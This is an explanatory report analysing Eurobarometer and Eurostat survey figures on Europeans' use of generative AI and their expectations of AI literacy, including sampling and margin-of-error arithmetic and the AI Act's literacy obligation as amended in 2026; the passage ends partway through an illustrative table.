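# AI use and AI literacy in Europe: what the Eurobarometer and Eurostat surveys show

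## The January 2026 report and the two surveys behind it

On 25 January 2026, the news site Euronews published Egle Markeviciute's *Who uses AI in Europe*, an article on how widely people and firms in the European Union use artificial intelligence (AI). Markeviciute reports that 64% of Europeans expect everyone to need AI literacy by 2030. AI literacy means the knowledge and skills to use AI systems sensibly and to judge their benefits and risks. She also reports that 32.7% of Europeans have used AI tools, and that use differs so starkly between EU countries that she suspects a taboo in some of them.

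The 64% comes from the Eurobarometer, the EU institutions' programme of public opinion polls, and the 32.7% comes from the yearly household survey of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The two surveys asked different people different questions. The Eurobarometer respondents all answered online, while the national institutes that collect Eurostat's data also interviewed people face to face and by telephone.

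Markeviciute cites the Eurobarometer for the 64% but gives no source for the 32.7%, so a reader could easily take both for findings of one poll. The two surveys did not put both questions to the same people, so subtracting one share from the other does not show that some 31% of Europeans think AI skills essential but do not use AI. The two shares add up to only 96.7%, so it is even arithmetically possible that no AI user agrees that AI skills are essential.

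### Where the article's figures come from

Markeviciute wrote the piece for EU Tech Loop, and Euronews republished it under an agreement. Cision's media directory entry, *EU Tech Loop*, describes the outlet as independent and "powered by Consumer Choice Center Europe", and dates its launch to 2024. According to Consumer Choice Center's staff profile, *Eglė Markevičiūtė*, she heads the organisation's work on digital and innovation policy and was earlier a deputy minister in Lithuania. The article is partly a policy argument for measurable targets for each member state and safer AI tools for pupils and teachers, but her numbers come mostly from public sources, and readers can check them.

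The 64% figure comes from Flash Eurobarometer 564, "Future needs in digital education", a short, quickly run poll on one subject. Eurobarometer's *Future needs in digital education* (2025), a factsheet on the Romanian results, gives the dates and the number of interviews. CDE Almería's *Digital skills need equal priority in schools alongside reading, maths, and science* (2025), a summary from a European documentation centre at a Spanish university, adds that the poll took place online and that the results came out on 11 December 2025.

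Other summaries of the same poll put the share at 63%, including Hatice Zeynep Şen's *Dijital Eğitimde Gelecekteki İhtiyaçlar Anketi*, a Turkish briefing, and Agence Europe's *Despite fears related to inequalities and AI use* (2025), a news brief that dates the publication to 15 December. The one-point difference is immaterial and may be due to rounding. Markeviciute's figure combines the people who "strongly agree" with those who "somewhat agree". If those shares were, say, 23.5% and 39.6%, they would round to 24% and 40%, which add up to 64%, but their exact total of 63.1% would round to 63%.

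Eurostat released the 32.7% figure on 16 December 2025, five days after the poll appeared. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) reported it that day as the share of people aged 16 to 74 who had used generative AI tools. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) rounds it to 33%. The Sofia Globe's report *Eurostat* (2025) gives a stark national range, from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark.

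Some of the article's Hungarian figures are less trustworthy. Markeviciute reports that 2.12% of Hungarians use generative AI for private purposes, 1.31% for work and 0.62% for formal education, and she calls the education figure highly unlikely. Even if no Hungarian used it for more than one purpose, these shares would add up to only about 4%. But in the ranking that The Sofia Globe reported, the three countries with the lowest use of any kind are Romania, Italy (19.9%) and Bulgaria (22.5%), so Hungary's overall rate must be at least 22.5%. The shares by purpose therefore look more like a fault in the data than evidence that few Hungarians use generative AI.

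Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes Eurostat's series, gives the household survey's size and question wording. *How do Europeans feel about using AI in education?* (Trindade Pereira, 2026), an earlier Euronews report on the poll, gives its youngest age group as 15 to 24.

| | Flash Eurobarometer 564 | Eurostat household survey, 2025 |
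|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | European Commission, within the Eurobarometer programme | National statistical institutes, for Eurostat |
| When people answered | 7 to 14 May 2025 | April to June 2025 in most countries |
| How many people | 25,781 in 27 countries | About 330,000 in the EU |
| Ages | 15 and over | 16 to 74 |
| How they answered | Online | Face to face, by telephone or online |
| What was at issue | Whether everyone will need to be AI-literate by 2030 | Whether the person had used generative AI tools in the last three months |
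| Result | 64% agree (63% in some summaries) | 32.7% had used them |
| Results published | 11 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Details from | Eurobarometer; CDE Almería; Trindade Pereira | Eurostat; Our World in Data; Cyprus Mail |

People answered both surveys in the spring of 2025, and the household survey covers use in roughly the first months of that year. The Euronews article therefore appeared about eight months after they gave the answers behind its two headline figures.

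### Opinion and use

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The household survey covers only this kind of AI. According to Our World in Data's wording of the question, respondents reported whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney in the last three months to create content like text, images, programming code or videos.

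Markeviciute's phrase, that Europeans "admit to having used AI tools", is looser than Eurostat's measure in two ways. "AI tools" could include machine translation or film recommendation software, which many people use without thinking of it as AI. "Having used" also has no time limit, whereas Eurostat counts someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and then stopped as a non-user. Someone who asked it for one birthday poem in March 2025 counts the same in Eurostat's figures as someone who works with it all day. The share of Europeans who have ever used generative AI must be at least 32.7%, and is presumably higher. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, mentions the three-month period when it gives the figure.

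The wording is also ambiguous in some cases, since a person who only looks things up with a chatbot may or may not regard that as creating content.

An opinion poll and an official statistic also differ in whether the answers can be checked against facts. People who agree that everyone will need AI literacy by 2030 are making a forecast or expressing an attitude, and no fact about 2025 could show them to be mistaken. Whether somebody opened ChatGPT in February is a matter of fact. The person may misremember it or keep quiet about it, but a server record could in principle settle it. Official statistics are figures that public bodies compile under common rules. For the household survey, EU law sets the age range and the period the questions cover, so Danish and Romanian figures are comparable, at least on paper. Eurostat also collects each person's age, education, employment situation and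 occupation, which allows comparisons between similar people in different countries.

### Samples and margins of error

Both surveys reached only a small fraction of the EU's population, so their results depend on how respondents were chosen. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Statistical institutes usually draw the sample from a population register, a census or a list of addresses, and then try to reach the people selected. For an online panel, a company recruits people who are willing to answer surveys on the internet, and selects respondents for each poll from among them. It commonly sets quotas, such as a set number of women aged 25 to 34, and then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in age and gender.

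Flash Eurobarometer 564 was an online poll. The archive entries for two nearby surveys in the series, the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer 562 (Citizens´ Attitudes towards Taxation)* (2026) and *Flash Eurobarometer 569 (EU Challenges and Priorities)* (2026), both list web-based interviews with a non-probability quota sample of people aged 15 and over. Number 564 presumably used the same design.

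The margin of error is the usual measure of how far a sample's result may lie from the true share through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample and the customary 95% level of confidence, the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share observed, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of people. Take 1,000 randomly chosen people, half of whom agree with some statement. Then *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25, which divided by 1,000 gives 0.00025. The square root of that is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031. The result is 50%, plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. If pollsters drew a thousand people again and again and worked out such a range each time, about 95 ranges in 100 would contain the true share.

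The margin of error is widest for a result of 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. A table the European Parliament prints with Eurobarometer results lists margins of 3.1 percentage points at 50%, 2.5 at 20% or 80%, and 1.9 at 10% or 90%.

The margin of error depends on the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many people. Flash Eurobarometer 564 included 1,000 interviews in Romania and an average of about 955 per country, so the 3-point example is about right for a single country. If two countries each have 1,000 respondents and results near 50%, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.4 points, and a smaller gap could be chance. For the EU as a whole, the formula gives about 0.6 points for the poll's 64% and less than 0.2 points for Eurostat's 32.7%. Real margins are somewhat larger because both surveys sample country by country and then weight the results.

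Strictly, the formula does not hold for an online panel, because it assumes random selection and panel members have selected themselves. People who never go online have no chance of taking part, and nobody knows the chance for everyone else. Quotas and weights correct only for characteristics that the pollster has measured, such as age.

Suppose that half of a population is comfortable with technology, and that 70% of this half agree with a statement, compared with 50% of the other half. The true share who agree is 60%. If 80% of a panel's members are comfortable with technology, the poll result will be about 66%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 respondents to 25,000 would reduce the random variation around 66% but would not correct the error.

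This matters in a poll about digital skills because people who are willing to fill in online questionnaires probably also tend to like digital things. That would push the 64% up by an unknown amount. Pollsters still quote the margin of error for panels. One pollster filed a notice with France's polling regulator, the Commission des sondages, about a poll in several European countries. The notice gave a margin of 2.5 points around a result of 20% for the 1,001 French respondents, who came from an internet panel and filled quotas. The arithmetic is correct for a random sample, but this sample was not random.

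Probability samples also have weaknesses. Some of the people selected refuse or never answer, which skews the result if AI users do so more or less often than others. The margin of error does not cover this bias either, nor the effects of faulty memory, question wording or an interviewer's presence.

### Percent and percentage points

In the Euronews article, Markeviciute writes that the use of AI among European enterprises has grown by "12.30%" since 2021. The increase was actually 12.3 percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. According to data.europa.eu, the share of firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, a relative increase of about 160%. Growth of 12.3% would have taken the share from 7.7% to only about 8.6%.

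She also writes percentage-point rises as percentages in the national figures for firms, so Denmark's "+18.14%" is a rise of 18.14 points. This mistake is common and appears on data.europa.eu itself. The portal reports that about half of young people in Romania and Italy use generative AI, compared with more than four in five in the leading countries, and gives the gap as "roughly 25 to 35 %", which is evidently in percentage points.

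### Four different results of 64%

The figure 64% recurs in this material with unrelated meanings. In the Euronews article, it is the share of poll respondents who expect everyone to need AI literacy. In Eurostat's account, it is the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used generative AI in the previous three months. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* gives the unrounded Eurostat figure as 63.8%.

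Eurostat's second 64% figure is the share of non-users whose main reason for not using the tools was that they felt no need for them. It is the figure most easily confused with the Euronews headline, which means nearly the opposite. Non-users make up 67.3% of people aged 16 to 74, so if all of them answered the question, those who felt no need are about 43% of that age group.

The Eurobarometer poll contains another 64% figure, which is not about AI. The Lisbon Council's *Perceptions of the the impact of digital technologies*, a data file from the poll, reports that 21% of respondents strongly agree and 43% somewhat agree that digital technologies can increase inequalities in education.

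## What Europeans expect: the Eurobarometer poll on digital education

The European Commission ran Flash Eurobarometer 564, the source of the 64%, to inform an education package planned for 2026, with a "2030 Roadmap" on digital education and skills, according to CDE Almería. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for skills, took the results as support for its plans, saying that Europeans "are calling for stronger action" (quoted in Polydorou, 2025, on the website Creatives Unite). Most of the poll is about schools, teachers and digital skills in general, and only a few questions concern AI.

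### The statement about 2030

Markeviciute gives the statement as "by 2030, everyone will need to be AI-literate", and Şen's Turkish version means the same. Agence Europe paraphrases it as "mastering AI will be essential in 2030", which is stronger, since mastery is more than literacy. For statements like this, the poll offered four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", plus "don't know".

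Şen cites the Commission's full report for the 63%, so 63% is the better figure to compare with her national results. The 64% is probably due to rounding, since Polydorou's and the Lisbon Council's figures also differ by one point on whether digital technologies make education more accessible and inclusive.

Markeviciute gives only the combined share who agreed with the statement about 2030, but answers to similar statements allow a rough estimate of how many agreed strongly. In the same poll, 69% of respondents agreed that schools should ban personal devices such as smartphones (45% of them strongly), 67% that digital technologies are too expensive for families (31% strongly), and 64% that these technologies can increase inequalities (33% strongly). If the answers about 2030 followed the same pattern, between 20% and 29% of all respondents strongly agreed, and most of the 64% who agreed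 with the 2030 statement did so only somewhat.

Many more people agreed that using AI takes skill. The Lisbon Council's *Perceptions of the importance of digital skills*, another data file from the poll, shows that 85% of respondents agreed that digital skills are necessary to use tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini safely and responsibly. At least 21% of respondents must therefore have agreed with this without agreeing that everyone will need AI literacy by 2030.

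The statement about 2030 is too vague to count as a forecast. Respondents presumably didn't take "everyone" literally, and read it as "most people" or "anyone with a job". "AI-literate" could mean knowing that chatbots make mistakes, or being able to use them well at work. EU law defines the term, but few respondents are likely to have had that definition in mind. Those who agreed that people "will need" to be AI-literate may have been predicting what jobs and public services will require, or wishing that schools would teach the subject. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because one person may think that AI will matter little, and another that it will become too easy to use for anyone to need training.

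People can also agree without intending to learn anything themselves, as a pensioner might if she is thinking of her grandchildren. Questions about a person's own needs can produce lower figures. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, about 4 in 10 workers surveyed by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, said they needed to develop their AI skills further. Only about 15% had received any AI training. Workers are a narrower group than the Eurobarometer's respondents, so the difference between 64% and 40% is only suggestive.

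### AI in schools

One question asked people to choose among three positions on AI in education. 54% said that AI can bring both benefits and risks, and that the education community should assess and explore both. Another 22% said that AI does not belong in the classroom, while 17% said that it can improve teaching and learning and that educators should not be afraid to experiment with it. The remaining 7% did not know.

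The 54% who chose the middle answer probably include people who lean either way, because it implies support for little more than further study. Among those who chose a clearer position, opponents outnumbered enthusiasts. According to Trindade Pereira, men and people aged 15 to 24 were more likely than others to favour experimenting. The middle answer was most popular in Finland (65%) and Estonia (63%), while outright opposition was highest in France (28%) and Ireland (27%).

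A much larger share, 81%, agreed that all teachers should have the skills to use and understand AI, including generative AI (35% strongly and 46% somewhat), while 14% disagreed. Respondents could agree with this and still have doubts about AI in lessons, since a teacher who keeps it out of the classroom may still have to recognise an essay that ChatGPT wrote.

Respondents could also choose up to three ways the EU could best support digital education. They most often chose EU standards for digital technology in education, for example on data privacy or AI (49%), followed by funding for equipment and internet connections (36%) and opportunities for people to improve their digital skills (35%). Because the first option mentions both privacy and AI, the 49% doesn't measure support for AI rules alone. Privacy is itself a common concern. In a newer Eurobarometer on what holds people back from using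 AI, the European Commission (2026) found that 39% were concerned about privacy or data protection, 36% about accuracy and 32% about ethics or misuse.

### How the format affects the answers

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or haste, or because they have never thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. They can detect it by putting opposite statements to two random halves of a sample. Suppose 64% of one half agree that everyone will need AI literacy by 2030, and 50% of the other half agree that some people will still manage without it. Nobody can consistently hold both views, so the shares should add up to no more than 100%. A total of 114% would be a sign of agreement bias.

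The closest the Eurobarometer comes to such a pair is two statements about fairness. According to the Lisbon Council's figures, 83% agreed that digital technologies make education more accessible and inclusive, and 64% agreed that they can increase inequalities in education. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% agreed with both statements. Both statements can be true, since a tablet may help a blind pupil while a poorer classmate goes without one. But agreement bias would produce the same pattern, and the poll cannot separate the two explanations.

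The scale also lacks a neutral midpoint, so people without a firm view have to pick a side or answer "don't know". Only 5% chose "don't know" on the statement about teachers' AI skills. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports on a nine-country survey that offered a neutral answer. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. That survey asked about something else, but it suggests that a good part of the "somewhat agree" group would have chosen a midpoint if there had been one.

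Conducting the survey online could also have skewed the findings. Leaving out people who are offline can have changed the EU result only slightly, because 94% of people had used the internet in the previous three months, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. If 64% of them agree and the other 6% of the population all disagree, the true share is 60%. If the other 6% all agree, it is 66%. Including more people over 74, who are less often online, would widen this range somewhat. The self-selection of panel members could cause a larger error.

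Some surveys reduce the problem by offering a paper questionnaire. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, describes a European Social Survey panel on AI in 11 countries whose members could answer online or on paper. The survey found ambivalence about a future shaped by AI, even among young people. But it asked different questions, so it does not show how much the online format affected the 64%.

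### Differences between countries

The table below shows the lowest and highest national shares that Şen and Trindade Pereira give for statements in the poll.

| Statement | EU | Lowest named | Highest named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone will need to be AI-literate by 2030 | 63% | Czechia 49% | Romania 76% |
| Schools should treat digital skills on a par with reading, maths and science | 78% | Luxembourg 66% | Romania 90% |
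| All teachers should have AI skills | 81% | Hungary, Netherlands 75% | Cyprus 91% |
| Schools and universities should teach everyone digital skills | 92% | Sweden 86% | Cyprus 98% |
| Digital skills are essential for participation in society | 89% | France, Germany 85% | Finland, Malta 96% |
| All teachers should be able to help students recognise disinformation | 89% | Belgium, France, Netherlands 85% | Portugal 95% |

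The statement about 2030 has the widest range, at 27 points. This is partly because fewer people agreed with it overall. When a statement has an EU average of 92%, no country can be more than 8 points above it. Şen also reports 52% for Estonia. With roughly 1,000 respondents in each country, the 24-point gap between Romania and Estonia is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3-point gap between Estonia and Czechia could easily be due to chance.

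### Expectation compared with use

Romania has the highest of these expectations and the lowest use of generative AI in the EU, 18% according to Eurostat. Estonia has a low expectation and one of the highest rates of use, 47%. Czechia has the lowest expectation of the three, but its rate of use is between the other two, at 35% according to *AI v Česku* (2026), an infographic from the Czech Statistical Office (ČSÚ). Across these three countries, the expectation that AI literacy will matter does not consistently fall as use of AI rises.

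A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same countries agree. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n × (n² − 1) )

where *d* is the difference between a country's two ranks, Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences, and *n* is the number of countries. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. By expectation, Romania, Estonia and Czechia rank first, second and third. By use, they rank third, first and second. The differences are −2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5.

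Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, although a coefficient of −0.5 looks like a moderate negative relationship. There are six ways to order three countries, and three of them give −0.5 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result half the time. Şen also seems to have picked these countries because their results were unusual. With all 27 countries, a coefficient beyond about 0.38 in either direction would be unlikely to arise by chance.

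Strong belief in AI skills can evidently go with high use of generative AI as well as low use. According to Trindade Pereira, support for the statement about teachers was strongest in Cyprus and Malta, and use of generative AI is high in both countries. Eurostat's rate for Malta is 47%. In Cyprus, according to Markeviciute's figures, 43% use it for private purposes alone, so total use must be at least that high.

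### Why so many Romanians agree

One possible reason for Romania's 76% is that people feel they lack skills. Radu Dumitrescu (2026) reported for Romania Insider that only 31.8% of Romanians have at least basic digital skills by Eurostat's measure, the lowest share in the EU. The EU average is about 60%. Estonians may feel less need to catch up. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes Estonia as having excellent digital public services and a high take-up of advanced technology.

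But people with low measured skills do not always feel that they lack skills. The Edge Institute's *Digitalizarea sistemului de educație în România* (2025) presents an Ipsos poll of 1,500 Romanians, who appear to rate their own digital skills at an average of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the midpoint. Across the EU, people who don't use generative AI cite lack of need nearly five times as often as lack of knowledge, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A felt lack of skills may play some part in Romania, but there is little evidence for it.

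The Eurobarometer's Romanian factsheet offers a better test because it shows Romania's answers alongside the EU average on many subjects. The table gives the total share of respondents who agree, with the share who strongly agree in brackets. The figures come from Eurobarometer, except those for 2030, which are Şen's.

| Statement | EU | Romania | Difference in total, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone will need to be AI-literate by 2030 | 63% | 76% | +13 |
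| Digital skills help protect people from disinformation | 80% (37%) | 91% (53%) | +11 |
| All teachers should have AI skills | 81% (35%) | 90% (50%) | +9 |
| Teachers should help children learn to use technology safely | 88% (38%) | 94% (58%) | +6 |
| Schools should promote technologies designed for learning | 87% (37%) | 92% (57%) | +5 |
| Schools and universities should teach everyone digital skills | 92% (49%) | 97% (67%) | +5 |
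| Families have a crucial role in teaching safe use | 87% (38%) | 92% (45%) | +5 |
| Using generative AI safely takes digital skills | 85% (40%) | 89% (54%) | +4 |
| All teachers should be able to help students recognise disinformation | 89% (47%) | 93% (60%) | +4 |
| Digital skills are essential for participation in society | 89% (42%) | 92% (55%) | +3 |
| Schools should teach young people to manage technology's effects on health | 92% (53%) | 95% (66%) | +3 |
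| Schools should ban personal devices such as smartphones | 69% (31%) | 61% (27%) | −8 |

Romanians agree more than other Europeans with every statement except the ban on devices. Of these, their lead is largest on AI literacy, but that statement also had the lowest agreement among Europeans, which left the most room for a lead. On the ten statements between the first and last rows, an average of 13% of Europeans did not agree, compared with 7.5% of Romanians, about two-fifths fewer. On AI literacy, the shares were 37% and 24%, about a third fewer. By this measure, Romanians differ from other Europeans no more on AI than on digital education in general.

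Romanian support for the ban on devices is 8 points below the EU average, well outside the margin of error. A national habit of agreeing would explain most of the table, but it would also have raised support for the ban. Romanians chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on the ban about as often as people in the EU as a whole (40% against 39%), so a simple preference for the ends of the scale doesn't explain the results either.

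The question about AI in the classroom also helps separate enthusiasm from agreement bias, because respondents could not answer it by agreeing out of habit. In Romania, 24% favoured experimenting, compared with 17% in the EU, and 16% said that AI does not belong in the classroom, compared with 22%. All these results are consistent with enthusiasm for digital education, including the reluctance to ban devices and the 90% who would put digital skills on a par with reading and maths. Agreement bias may still have raised the 76% figure, since a person can be both enthusiastic and inclined to say yes.

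The contrast between Romanians' high expectations for AI literacy and their low use of AI may arise partly because the two surveys reached different people. Fewer than a third of Romanians have basic digital skills, so the 1,000 who completed the online questionnaire are probably more comfortable with technology than the rest of the population. Eurostat's figure of 18% using AI comes from a sample meant to include less comfortable people too. The Romanians who expect everyone to need AI literacy may therefore use AI much more than the national rate suggests.

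## What AI literacy means in EU law and how much of it people have

The Eurobarometer poll left respondents to decide what "AI-literate" means. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has included a definition of AI literacy in Article 3 since 2024. Article 4 obliges organisations to promote AI literacy among the people who use AI for them. EU lawmakers weakened that obligation in July 2026 but kept it.

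The definition sets no standard that surveys could use to test people, so evidence on Europeans' skills comes from looser measures, such as how skilled people feel, what they have done online and whether they have had any training.

### The legal definition

*AI literacy*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that helps enforce the Act, gives the Act's full definition. AI literacy is the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers providers, which develop AI systems, deployers, which use them, and "affected persons", such as a job applicant whose CV an AI system has ranked.

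How much someone needs to know depends on their role, because the definition takes account of each group's rights and obligations. A recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants may need to know that the system can favour men, while an applicant may only need to know that a machine ranked her and how to object. The definition sets no levels or pass mark, so nobody can work out what share of Europeans are AI-literate in the legal sense.

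### Whom Article 4 obliges

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to AISO Learn, a website that explains the Act to employers. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI on their behalf. They had to consider what these people already knew, the context in which they would use the AI, and the people it would affect.

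The Bundesnetzagentur applies the obligation to organisations of any size in any sector, to chatbots as well as specialised systems, and to contractors as well as employees. The obligation covers, for example, a two-person accountancy firm that uses ChatGPT to draft letters and a school whose teachers use it to prepare lessons.

As worded, though, Article 4 does not cover the pupils, who do not use AI on the school's behalf, or people who use a chatbot at home. It also gives affected persons no right to training, although the definition of AI literacy includes them. The obligation therefore covers far fewer people than the Eurobarometer's statement about 2030, which refers to "everyone".

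### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and reduce the burden on business. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal would have replaced the obligation on organisations with encouragement. The European Parliament wanted to keep an obligation, and its summary of its amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, lists a requirement for organisations to help improve their staff's AI literacy. Parliament passed the whole set of amendments by 569 votes to 45.

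The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

The old wording was about achieving a result, though "to their best extent" softened it, and the new wording is about effort. Suppose a firm sends all its staff on a suitable course, and some of them still paste customers' medical details into a public chatbot. Under the old text, an inspector could have asked whether the staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the new one, the firm has a good defence if its measures suited its staff and the systems they use. A firm that does nothing breaches either version.

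The lawmakers say in the regulation's preamble that strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation. They add that data show an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms, but the preamble gives no figures. The regulation also requires the Commission and the member states to support organisations' efforts, and the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

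The Bundesnetzagentur says employers do not need to hire an AI officer, buy a standard course or have their training certified. But it recommends that they keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

National authorities began enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), a blog post by MuchSkills, which sells skills software. If that date is right, enforcement started six days after the amendment took effect, and no authority ever enforced the stricter original version. As of late 2026, the weaker obligation is in force, so accounts from the proposal stage, in which the EU was about to drop it, are out of date.

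### The framework for schools

The most detailed official description of what an AI-literate person can do is the AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) presented on 18 June 2026. Its four domains are engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and shaping AI. Engaging with AI would include asking a chatbot about the French Revolution and checking its answer, while managing AI would include deciding which parts of a task to hand over. According to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*, the framework also sets out competences, expectations for learners and classroom examples.

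Schools do not have to use the framework, since member states set their own education policy. But it may also influence workplaces, because the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's regulation lists it as one of the models public authorities could draw on when they help employers comply with Article 4.

### What became of the 2030 Roadmap

The Commission's "2030 Roadmap" on digital education, which the Eurobarometer poll was meant to inform, does not seem to have appeared under that name. The Commission had announced it for the third quarter of 2026, according to Binder's briefing for the European Parliament, *2030 Roadmap on the future of digital education and skills*. In April 2026, a Commission news item, *Shaping the future of digital education*, still described the roadmap as a key element of a broader education package.

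By 30 July both the name and the date had changed. The European Commission's *Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, a call for public comments, set out plans for the last quarter of the year. Digital education had become one of three strands, alongside basic skills and the teacher shortage. This strand was mainly meant to address schools' dependence on cloud services, learning platforms and AI tools from outside the EU, and only one sentence was about AI literacy.

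The Commission presented the package on 5 November 2026. The Spanish title of its main document, given in InfoEUROPA's *Una base educativa más sólida para todos* (2026), translates as "a stronger educational foundation for all in the age of artificial intelligence". Neither that title nor Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) mentions a 2030 Roadmap. The Commission has most likely merged its digital plans into the package.

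The package covers AI literacy at greater length than the July document did. According to EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026), the Commission will draw up learning outcomes for different ages and guidance on assessment, both based on the framework for schools. It will also pilot an AI Literacy Certificate from the 2027/28 school year. Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026) reports that the certificate is for 15-year-olds and quotes the Commission's Roxana Mînzatu, who expects it to help pupils "check what it [AI] tells them, spot manipulation, and know when to switch off".

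Two days before the package came out, the Commission also set up a consortium through which member states can develop digital and AI services for schools together. Eight countries had asked for it, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión impulsa un paquete para mejorar las capacidades básicas* (2026). From 2027, a new EU network will advise schools on their readiness for AI.

None of this obliges a national government to teach AI literacy. In July the Commission described the planned actions as not legally binding, and when the package came out, member states' ministers had yet to adopt its two recommendations, on basic skills and on teachers. The certificate could still set a standard that an individual can pass or fail, which Article 4 does not set. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reports that it will go to "successful" pupils, which implies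 some form of assessment.

### How skilled people feel

Special Eurobarometer 554, conducted in April and May 2024, asked people to rate their own skill with recent digital technologies, with AI as one example. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026), which compares Denmark and Romania, reports that 89% of Danes and 56% of Romanians considered themselves skilled enough to use these technologies in daily life. Younger and better-educated respondents were the most likely to feel that way.

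With about 1,000 respondents in each country, the margin of error for the 33-point gap is less than 4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the answers are about two and a half years old. The question also covered more than AI, so a Dane who is comfortable with online banking but has never used ChatGPT could reasonably have said yes.

Lucau and colleagues find no gap between Romania and Denmark, however, in scores for knowledge of AI specifically. The scores come from a survey that the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran from November 2024 to January 2025. This does not show that Romanians know as much about AI as Danes do, because these scores, too, are self-reported, and the Romanian respondents came from an online panel with an unusually large share of graduates.

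### What people have done online

Eurostat measures basic digital skills by asking people in its household survey what they have done, rather than how good they are. The indicator covers five areas: finding and judging information, communicating, creating content, staying safe and solving problems. People count as having at least basic skills if they report at least one listed activity, such as sending an email or changing a privacy setting, in every area.

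That is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that 90% of people qualify in each area, and that qualifying in one area has no bearing on the others. The share who qualify in all five is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. In practice the same people tend to do well in several areas, so the overall share would be higher. But a country can have a mediocre result without a glaring weakness in any one area.

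The EU wants 80% of people aged 16 to 74 to have at least basic digital skills by 2030. The European Commission (2025) put the share of adults with such skills at 56%, although it estimated that 90% of jobs require them. The 56% comes from the 2023 survey, and the share had risen to about 60% by 2025, a gain of 2 points a year. At that pace it would reach only about 70% by 2030. Meeting the target would require a gain of 4 points a year from 2025.

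The indicator is only a rough measure of AI literacy. One of the listed activities, checking whether information found online is true, is close to what a careful chatbot user does, but most of the others have little to do with AI. The indicator also records recent activity rather than skill, so a retired engineer who had no reason to edit a document or install a program in recent months may fall short of "basic", while an office worker who does both badly may pass.

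### Why self-rated and tested skill can differ

In Romania, 56% of people felt sufficiently skilled in 2024, but only 31.8% had at least basic skills on Eurostat's measure. The surveys took place at different times and covered slightly different age groups, so the 24-point difference is only approximate. It is still large enough that many Romanians who felt sufficiently skilled must have fallen short of Eurostat's standard.

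They were not necessarily overconfident, because the Eurobarometer asked about the skills people need in daily life, which vary from person to person. A farmer who only makes video calls to his grandchildren may have all the digital skills he needs and still not qualify in four of Eurostat's five areas.

Other people misjudge themselves because judging a skill takes some of that skill. Judging one's own skill is harder with AI than with most technology. Someone who cannot attach a file to an email finds out at once, but someone who believes a chatbot's false answer about a tax deadline gets no error message and may go on feeling competent until they are fined.

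People also rate themselves against those around them, which can distort comparisons between countries even where self-ratings work tolerably well within each one. In one hypothetical country, 60% of people can spot a false chatbot answer. Of those who can, 70% call themselves skilled, as do 40% of those who can't. In a second country, only 40% can spot a false answer, but standards are lower, so 90% of those who can and 70% of those who can't call themselves skilled. Overall, 58% of people in the first country and 78% in the second call themselves skilled, even though fewer people in the second can spot a false answer.

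| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Can spot the false answer | 60% | 40% |
| Capable and call themselves skilled | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |
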